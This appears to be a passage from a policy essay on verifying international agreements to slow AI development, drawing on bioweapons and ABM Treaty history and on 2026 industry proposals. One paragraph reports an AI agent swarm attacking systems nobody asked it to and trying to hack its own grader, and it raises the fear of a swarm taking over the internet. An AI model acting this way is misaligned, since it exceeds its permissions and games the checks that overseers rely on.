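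| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A regime to slow AI belongs in the row on data centres. The agreements that countries could already verify more closely resemble the side payments that might persuade a rival to join. So a country could confirm that it had received the promised chips more easily than that its rival had slowed down.

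Verification of AI development starts with chips because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. Harack and colleagues expect states to use satellite images and spies to estimate how much their rivals are investing in computing power and electricity, and to check for undeclared sites. But verifying a limit on training runs requires knowing what the chips are computing, and states cannot reliably learn that from outside without the cooperation of the country being inspected.

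The rules also have to cover more than the largest sites. The Oxford researchers assume that developers will be able to train one model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. They add that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover those too. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed is similarly broad.

Another difficulty is finding a rule that inspectors can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries would ideally restrict dangerous AI, perhaps by requiring international approval of the argument that a system is safe. Because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for that, the paper mostly considers limits on the computation used in training. These limits are easier to check, but they gradually become less effective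 as algorithms improve.

A limit on measured capability would not have this weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, might be key to coordinating a slowdown (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). But any limit on capability raises the problem of unreleased models again, since someone has to test them before the public knows they exist.

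The choice of rule also affects which tools engineers should build. *AI Verification is needed*, by the verification-tool developer Amodo, gives some examples. An inspector might want to confirm that a company is using a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following the agreed code and data. Some tools can check several such claims and others only one, so Amodo wants governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most. Amodo sells these tools, so it has an interest in getting an answer, but it is right that engineers cannot finish a tool for a rule nobody has chosen.

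### Checking a computation without seeing it

Cryptography may help keep inspectors from learning too much. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another party, which sees only the result, that the right program ran on the right data.

Harack and colleagues describe how this could work for AI:

1. While a data centre trains or runs a model, hardware there produces short codes called cryptographic commitments. Each code is tied to particular data without revealing them, so the owner cannot substitute different data later.
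2. The owner sends the real data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and can inspect.
3. The neutral data centre confirms that the data match the codes, then tests whether the computation followed the rules. The other country can supply some of the tests and keep them secret.
4. Both countries learn the verdict, but neither sees the other's data.

The codes could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new, separate devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce and install such devices in as little as several months, though they see open questions about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale.

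Adding new security features to chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the features and then replace much of the existing stock of chips. Proving that a new chip has no hidden functions may also be extremely difficult, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices separate from the chips do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together.

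If the system worked perfectly, it would remove the conflict between transparency and security. In the invented race, more detection would no longer increase what a rival could gain by theft or sabotage, so both sides could accept the 89% detection that the regime needs without a penalty. The Oxford researchers do not expect perfection. Both versions require continuous hardware monitoring and extremely good security, and the neutral data centre would be an attractive target because it would hold secrets from both countries.

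Countries might also insist that inspectors check sensitive work only after a delay. Harack and colleagues list the length of that delay among the points governments would have to negotiate. In the terms of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the delay adds to the detection lag, so a delay that persuades countries to accept inspections could also make cheating worthwhile.

### People as a check

Inspectors and whistleblowers could be used sooner than new hardware. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should depend mainly on people, who can be unreliable or leak secrets, but would use them alongside technical checks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends legal protection for employees who can confirm or contradict what their company says. It notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems,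 but argues that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

Evaluators inside a company could shorten the time it takes rivals to learn that the company has built a model. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, one of METR's 2026 reports drew on a tester's three weeks inside Anthropic. But this works only if evaluators can tell the company's rivals what they find, or at least report a breach.

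Between countries, evaluators also need counterparts with enough authority to act on their findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many Chinese agencies with an interest in AI but finds none with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

Since every method has weaknesses, most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people. If the layers were fully independent, each would need about a 31% chance of detecting cheating for the six together to reach 89%. With the penalty of 20, each would need about 12%. These figures are the best case, because real layers would sometimes fail together, for instance if all six covered only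 the sites that a country had declared.

### What is ready

In mid-2025, Baker found that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built or tested under pressure. The Oxford researchers thought a few years of serious effort would be enough for data centres. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) found only a small group of engineers working on the problem in August 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) divides the possible methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It reports that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

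Countries could still verify a crude pause without these tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by the non-specialist David (in Somerville), concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

A shutdown of this kind could do more harm than good. If crude verification raised the safety cost in the invented race from 10% to 20%, the regime would be worth 0.95 × 0.80 × 60 = 45.6 to each side, and both would prefer the open race. Better verification therefore matters even where inspectors can already detect cheating, because it lowers the safety cost.

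Nuclear inspections offer two models for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of material that could go into weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers each of the agency's methods as a guide for AI. Arms control treaties instead let states check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Panda complains that writers on AI often mix the two. The agency's methods suit checks on data centres within a country, but a pause between the United States and China would also need the two governments to agree on how to judge each other's behaviour.

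Governments can make some preparations without a treaty. Harack and colleagues suggest that they keep better track of chips, and build AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that later inspections would expose less. They point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and helped make the 1987 treaty possible. The earlier ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it.

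## Whether rivals keep treaties that cost them capability

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in April 1972. In May they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Both treaties committed the two rivals to do without a military capability. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban on a huge scale, while both countries mostly kept to the ABM Treaty for 30 years, until the United States gave notice and withdrew.

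### A weapon the United States did not want

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the treaty and without any Soviet promise in return. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, issued the order as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which limited the government's biological research to defence.

National Security Council staff summarized the military reasoning that October. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation would come late, because the victim had to notice the attack, strike back and then wait for the disease to spread. In an all-out nuclear war, germ weapons would add little. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Milder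 agents might help only in a first strike on a poor country that could not respond. The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full arsenal.

Nixon saw no use for biological weapons, even as a deterrent. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), a legal study of the Biological Weapons Convention, reports that he told staff, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

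The spread of such weapons was a bigger worry. They were cheap, and the National Security Council's staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's there, argued that the United States had a strong interest in keeping other countries from getting them. A cheap substitute for nuclear weapons might greatly help a country that has none, but it adds nothing for a country with thousands of warheads. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy* notes that countries negotiating disarmament may care less about competition between themselves than about their advantage over third parties, which fits this case well.

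Nixon also had domestic reasons to end the programme. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, describes growing public criticism of the programme during the Vietnam War and a president eager for credit as a peacemaker. Nixon announced the decision at Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, to get as much favourable publicity as possible.

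The United States therefore gave up almost no safety, and may have come out ahead once the political benefits are included. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it corresponds to a state that pauses whatever its rival does, so its restraint is poor evidence that a great power will give up something it values.

Even so, Wampler reports that the CIA kept a small stock of biological agents after the order, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox. A Senate investigation exposed the stock in 1975.

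### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, reprinted by the National Academies Press, has 15 short articles. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They had nine months to destroy what they already held. In return, they may take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

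The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council, so it could block an investigation of itself.

Other treaties of the period had some way of checking compliance. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introduction to the convention for the United Nations, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the US–Soviet nuclear treaties on satellites and other equipment that could observe a country from outside. Neither method suited biological weapons in 1972. The 1969 summary described intelligence on foreign biological weapons as necessarily very limited and the threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable". James Lewis recalls in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think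 tank, that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce germs.

The lack of inspections did not much concern the United States, which had already decided to do without the weapons, and it made the convention easy for the Soviet Union to sign. A state loses nothing by signing a promise it can safely break, so every government's participation condition was easy to meet. The UN General Assembly approved the convention by 110 votes to none, but that vote does not show that each country preferred an effective ban to its outside option.

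### The largest secret programme in history

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since a secret decree of 1928. Around the time Nixon stopped the American programme, the Soviet leadership chose to expand its own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and the start of the new programme to about 1972. That programme aimed to use genetic engineering, then new, to make bacteria and viruses that were more effective weapons than natural strains.

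Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to serve civilian purposes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made tons of anthrax if Moscow had ordered it.

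The reasons for the decision are still partly unknown because Russia keeps the records secret. Zilinskas considers the threats Soviet leaders saw abroad, how the Soviet system approved new weapons, and the backwardness of Soviet biology. Biologists wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country and used its potential military uses to win support.

Suspicion of the United States also played a part. In their history of the Soviet programme, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that the US government ran a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, falsely implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. They call this "a horrendous mistake". The campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their own programme. Wampler thinks the discovery of the CIA's stock probably did the same.

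If the Soviet Union armed mainly because it feared that the United States was arming, the two countries were in a trust dilemma, and inspections might have solved it. If it wanted the weapons anyway, inspections could only have exposed the programme. The programme's size and the biologists' interest in it suggest that the Soviet Union wanted the weapons anyway, but this can't be settled without the leadership's own papers.

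### How the breach came to light

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The affected neighbourhood was downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The National Security Archive describes heated exchanges between Washington and Moscow throughout the 1980s. *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, in The Moscow Times, reported that researchers from both countries later traced the spores to the facility after interviewing survivors and studying public health records.

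The United States had strong suspicions after Sverdlovsk but could not prove them. It got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By then the detection lag was about 17 years from the start of the new programme.

The response was mild. Hoffman recounts that President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December and did not raise the subject. The Berlin Wall had fallen a few weeks earlier, and they had Germany's future to discuss. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, reading from talking points that Soviet officials had drafted to continue the cover-up. British and American experts visited some of the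 sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

Western governments had evidence of an enormous Soviet breach of the ban on biological weapons but did not want to punish it publicly. Issue linkage can help a treaty by giving its members more to lose if they break it. Here it discouraged enforcement, because punishing the Soviet Union would have put at risk its cooperation in more important negotiations.

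Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president after the Soviet collapse, ordered the offensive work to stop and admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention. Zilinskas reports that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to calling the programme purely defensive. Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

### Whether the treaty still left the United States better off

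The Soviet biological weapons programme made the United States less safe, but whether the treaty was a bad deal for the United States depends on what would have happened without it. The United States would probably have stayed out of such weapons anyway, for the reasons Nixon had in 1969, and the Soviet Union already had a four-decade-old programme.

The treaty would have left the United States worse off if it had encouraged the Soviet expansion, for example by offering Soviet planners the prospect of a monopoly. The treaty itself is unlikely to have done so, because Zilinskas dates the Soviet leadership's decision to between 1969 and 1971, and the two superpowers introduced their agreed draft only in August 1971. Nixon's earlier announcement could have encouraged the expansion, but the available records don't show that it did.

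False confidence in the convention could also have done harm by leading a country to neglect its vaccines and intelligence work. But the convention permits defensive research, which the United States continued. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, which were its main deterrent against a biological attack.

The convention's benefits came mainly from countries other than the Soviet Union. It had 183 members by early 2021, according to Tuzmukhamedov, and it was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Some of those members would never have built biological weapons anyway. But the convention removed the excuse that everyone else was building them, and it offered peaceful technology to countries that did not. For a nuclear power that feared the spread of cheap weapons, this was probably worth more than what it gave up by joining, even though the Soviet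 Union, a founding member, cheated. On this reading, the convention met the participation condition for the United States and probably created value overall, but it was never self-enforcing for the Soviet Union.

### The attempt to add inspections

Members tried to repair the convention. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information on their research centres and defensive programmes, though the promise had no legal force. From 1994 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits and monitoring.

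The United States ended the talks in July 2001. According to Wampler, it objected that the protocol might miss cheating, expose defensive research and reveal companies' confidential business information. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues draw lessons for AI from this episode and expect countries to accept only as much transparency as they think the danger justifies.

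The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe explains part of the refusal, but much of the sensitive information belonged to drug and biotechnology companies that made no weapons. Inspectors would have had to visit these companies because their equipment could be used to make them. The United States had given up a capability of little value in 1969 without much difficulty, but thirty years later it would not accept the commercial cost of checking whether others had done the same.

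### Why each side might prefer to stay open to attack

In 1967, US defence secretary Robert McNamara urged Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. The case for limiting these defences rests on how the other side would respond to them.

Suppose each country wants to be sure that 400 of its warheads would get through if it retaliated. One builds defences that can stop 300 warheads, at a cost of 3 for each warhead stopped. Its rival adds 300 warheads at a cost of 1 each. The defender has spent 900 and the rival 300, and 400 warheads would still get through. If both build defences and both respond, each spends 1,200 and neither is safer. These numbers are invented, but American experts who opposed missile defence believed that extra warheads would cost less than the defences needed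 to stop them.

Partial defences might also make a crisis more dangerous. A system that can stop 500 warheads would be of little use against a full attack with 2,000. But if its owner struck first and destroyed all but 500 of the other side's warheads, the system could stop the entire retaliation. Each government would know this, so in a crisis each would have more reason to fear a first strike and to launch one.

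By this reasoning, a treaty that leaves both countries undefended is a Pareto improvement on a race to build defences. It should also be easier to enforce than a ban on biological weapons, because a side that secretly built defences would be safer only until its rival added warheads, at a third of the cost. If defences were cheaper than warheads, the defender would spend 300 and its rival 900, and a rich country might welcome the race.

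### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The Soviet Union had been building missile defences around Moscow since the early 1960s. On 5 March 1969, the US National Security Council debated whether to go ahead with an American system. According to the minutes, David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, called the problem complex, with "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead" (National Security Council, 1969). Nixon still went ahead with a system called Safeguard, mainly to protect missile silos. It survived a tied vote in the Senate that August.

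The treaty that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972 allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. It banned them from defending their whole territory and from developing or testing systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1974 the two countries cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one in North Dakota.

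Each side would watch the other by satellite and other remote means, and neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were meant to detect. A joint commission dealt with disputes in private. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy* notes that the two governments never invited anyone else to take part. Either government could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

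The treaty set special rules for large radars, because a nationwide defence would need them and they take years to build. A country that had finished its radars could add interceptors fairly quickly, so radar construction gave the other side early warning of a breakout. New radars for detecting incoming missiles therefore had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over its interior.

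### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed anywhere. The Reagan administration replied that its shape and direction were wrong for that purpose, and declared it a violation. Moscow complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

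The United States could see the radar clearly, but the two governments argued for six years about its purpose. The United States neither left the treaty nor built a forbidden radar in return. It kept accusing the Soviet Union publicly, and said in 1988 that it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar came down. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

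The same minister denied the biological weapons programme the following August. Several things had changed in those ten months, and the germ programme was a far graver breach, but it was also much easier to hide. It looked like a pharmaceutical industry, whereas the radar stood in the open and an American congressional delegation had already walked around it.

The radar's purpose was probably less sinister than many Americans feared. It was meant to fill a gap in Soviet early warning. The treaty permitted early-warning radars, but planners seem to have chosen a prohibited site because a lawful one in the far north would have been much more expensive. The Soviet Union never finished the radar, and the breach gave it no working defence.

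### Whether the treaty mattered

The treaty's supporters argue that it stabilised the arms race. Without it, each country would have built defences out of fear that the other was about to, and then built more missiles to get past the other's defences. Under the treaty, each could see that the other would not build a nationwide defence, so neither had to plan for one.

A sceptic can reply that the treaty only limited a technology that already worked poorly. The interceptors of the time carried nuclear warheads, whose explosions could blind the radars that guided them. The American site in North Dakota became fully operational in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. The 1974 cut to one site each also required little sacrifice, since neither country had built the second site it gave up. The arms race continued too. An agreement signed alongside the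 treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries later added thousands of warheads.

The 1970s mostly support the sceptic, although the United States abandoned a second silo site in Montana where work had begun. The 1980s are better evidence that the treaty constrained someone. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for a much more ambitious missile defence, based partly in space. In 1985 the administration claimed that the treaty permitted tests of such systems, but the Senate resisted that reading. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether to confine the American research to the laboratory. Neither leader would have let so much depend on the treaty's terms if those terms had restricted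 nothing of value.

Still, the space-based system was nowhere near ready, so the treaty mostly restricted a weapon that people hoped to build, not one that worked. Because the technology was weak, both sides gave up little by signing, and the treaty then gave them a reason not to test each other's intentions by building defences. It is less clear that the treaty could have survived if one side had found a defence that worked well against the other's full arsenal.

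New START, a 2011 treaty between the United States and Russia that limited nuclear weapons, also lost part of its enforcement without immediately collapsing. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, though this was harder to confirm without inspections. Such promises are easiest to believe when neither side has much use for more weapons.

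### How the outside option changed

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The American outside option had improved for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union was gone, and Russia was too poor for an arms race. Second, North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the administration wanted to be able to stop a few missiles from a small hostile state.

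In the earlier example, a defence costing three times as much as the warheads it stops is a bad investment against a superpower. Against a state with ten warheads, it would cost the price of 30 warheads, which the United States could easily afford, and that state might not be able to build many more. The treaty allowed one site with 100 interceptors, and the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors on land by 2017. But the treaty would have banned those interceptors, which were placed in Alaska and California to protect the whole country, as well as the defences the United States had added at sea.

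The treaty stopped meeting the participation condition for one member, which withdrew under its exit clause rather than cheating. Russia got six months' notice and could plan its response.

Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. By the time the withdrawal took effect, the two countries had already agreed to cut deployed warheads further. Russia also declared itself free of START II, which had been signed but never took effect and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Such missiles were the kind of cheap answer to missile defence that the ABM Treaty's supporters had predicted. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the American withdrawal, although work on at least one had begun in Soviet times.

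The ABM Treaty did better on the three tests than the biological weapons ban. It probably saved both countries money and reduced the danger to them somewhat. Both preferred it to their outside options for almost 30 years. The one serious breach ended when the Soviet Union tore down the radar that violated the treaty.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the capability given up | Very low for the United States, higher for Soviet planners | Low for both against a superpower's arsenal |
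| Visibility of cheating | Poor. Proof came from a defector after about 17 years | Good. Satellites saw the radar before it was finished |
| Response to a breach | Private protests and a few visits | Public accusations and a block on new treaties, until the radar came down |
| Change in outside options | Genetic engineering made the weapons more attractive to the Soviet Union | The Soviet collapse and new missile powers made leaving attractive to the United States |

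In each case, a change in technology or in the balance of power weakened the treaty. The United States then withdrew openly from the ABM Treaty, whereas the Soviet Union could stay in the biological weapons ban and secretly violate it. When compliance with a regime is hard to check, a dissatisfied member has no reason to withdraw.

### Commercial value

Only governments paid for biological weapons and missile defences, and no industry lost its market when they stopped. A regime for AI would limit capabilities that companies sell, so its safety cost would be much higher than that of either treaty.

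In the invented race in the first section, safety measures reduced the regime's value to each side by 10%, to 51.3, and without penalties inspectors had to catch 89% of cheats. If restraint required no sacrifice, as was nearly true of the biological ban for the United States, the regime would be worth 0.95 × 60 = 57, and inspectors would have to catch (78.2 − 57)/30.2, or about 70%. A regime therefore needs better enforcement when it requires more sacrifice, and the biological ban lacked even the enforcement needed when the sacrifice is small.

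A commercial technology is also harder to define as a weapon. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, credits the broad wording of the biological ban with keeping it relevant through decades of scientific progress. The ban covers any germ that lacks a peaceful justification, including ones nobody had imagined in 1972. But the same wording now leads to arguments about when a general-purpose laboratory becomes a weapons programme. The ABM Treaty limited the number of sites and interceptors, which satellites could check, but it barely addressed whether a small state's missiles would one day justify a different kind of defence.

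AI negotiators face the same choice between a broad ban on dangerous systems and a measurable limit, such as a cap on computing power. Lewis argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that will last. The choice of threshold would also favour one side. In talks on conventional weapons, Lewis writes, China was always careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

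Satellites can find large data centres, but what those data centres are computing is as open to dispute as the purpose of the radar at Krasnoyarsk was. The dispute over the radar lasted six years and did little damage because the radar was useless until it was complete. There would be much less time to resolve a dispute over a data centre that was already training a forbidden model.

### Private developers

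The two superpowers' governments owned the weapons these treaties covered, yet the CIA still kept germs that the president had ordered destroyed. The leading AI developers are companies, so a government that signed an agreement in good faith would also have to control firms that might gain by breaking it.

The biological ban deals with this by requiring each member to prevent forbidden work on its own territory. In 2004 the Security Council also ordered all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. Giordano finds that countries enforce such laws unevenly, and that start-ups, universities and contract laboratories can now do work that once needed a state programme. Frontier AI development remains more concentrated because it requires so many chips, and this concentration makes the firms easier for a government to supervise.

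Giordano wants companies and researchers in a permanent forum linked to the convention, and warns that rules made without them will achieve little. Lewis thinks that letting private leaders take part as equals with states would turn a negotiation into a seminar. Both could be right, because companies are needed to work out how to apply a rule, but only governments can commit a country to it. Even without a seat at the talks, companies would have influence through concern for commercial secrecy, which was one of the American objections to the biological weapons protocol of 2001, and AI companies have much more to protect.

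### A danger that also strikes the cheater

A state that cheated on either treaty had little reason to fear succeeding. A working missile defence would have been dangerous only because of how the enemy might react. A country that lost control of an advanced AI could be destroyed by it, which is the main reason to hope that an AI regime would need less enforcement than these treaties did.

Biological weapons come closest to having this feature. Lewis describes them as easy to make but hard to use, and just as likely to infect the attacker. That may help explain why states have so seldom used them, but the Soviet Union still made them. In 1937 a Soviet researcher, Abram Berlin, unknowingly caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where two more people caught it. All three died. Zilinskas recounts that the Kremlin decided the institute had endangered the capital and moved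 it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. After the deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the programme's managers lied about the cause and kept working for more than a decade.

Soviet leaders could treat these accidents as a problem of safety procedures and secrecy because the deaths numbered only a few dozen. A government that expected an AI accident to be similarly limited might also tighten its precautions and continue in secret. Only leaders who believed that the danger could not be contained would have a selfish reason to stop. Lewis's impression is that China worries about the risks of AI but believes it can manage them without pausing development.

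## Whether today's AI companies and governments meet the conditions

Outsiders can't directly observe what leaders believe about the danger. Almost every leading actor spoke in favour of AI safety in 2026, but such statements are weak evidence, because an actor that wants its rivals to slow down gains by sounding willing to slow down too. Actions that sacrifice money, speed or competitive position are better evidence of what an actor would accept, but they were much rarer than statements.

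### What the company heads offered

Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things had changed by September 2026. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

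The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and alone, and by November it was working with evaluators. But working with evaluators doesn't slow a company down, and the steps that would slow Anthropic all depend on others. A company could make this offer because it wants restraint but fears being the only one to practise it, or because it wants credit for restraint it expects never to have to practise.

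Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year fits either reading. In April it limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards, so it was willing to hold back a product for a couple of months at its own expense. But in February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement held that against it in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that racing to the front draws others into the race.

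Axios reported in December that three other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, had backed the September call. None of them gave anything up by doing so.

Employees had moved first, in July, when more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter commits nobody to using those tools. Employees don't set a company's speed, but they have some influence because companies compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few of these messages, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.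 If so, some safety measures partly offset their own burden by attracting staff, though a delay of several months probably would not.

### A law that binds everyone

The November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and Amodei believes companies can build it safely.

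Gan's model of three racing labs helps explain why a company head might sincerely ask for such a law and still refuse to go first. Each lab in the model would delay by a month on its own only if the hazard fell by at least 8.3 percentage points, so waiting 60 to 90 days alone would require a drop of about 17 to 25 points. If a law made all three wait and left their chances of winning unchanged, only impatience would count against the delay, and a drop of 0.5 to 0.75 points would be enough. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the difference between waiting alone and waiting together would be large under most assumptions about the prize.

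A company's call for legislation is somewhat better evidence than a general endorsement of safety, because the company might get the law it asks for. But while the president opposes strong rules, such a call isn't much better evidence, since a company can ask for a law with little risk of having to obey it.

### Whether the American lead can pay for the delay

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This amounts to saying that the participation condition holds for the leading companies and the United States.

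The claim is easier to defend for a short delay than for the extra year or two Amodei wants before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Gaining one year would take about four to six waits of 60 to 90 days each. The American lead over China is about six or seven months, according to estimates earlier in this account. If China kept going at full speed, two or three waits would use up that lead.

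This arithmetic is crude and probably overstates the loss. Companies can do other work during a wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. Amodei's main answer, however, is to slow China by other means. The November essay calls for the United States to keep its export controls while seeking safety cooperation. Mowshowitz reports that the essay also supports three bills on export controls: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

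This might preserve the American lead, but it makes the plan less of a shared regime. The United States could make the first few waits on its own by using up some of its lead. To wait a full year, it would need either China's agreement or controls that delayed China by several more months. Nobody has shown that tighter controls would cause that much delay, and China has less reason to cooperate if the United States is trying to slow it down.

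### What six companies signed

On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

The fullest description comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

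- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks systems it wasn't meant to enter
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

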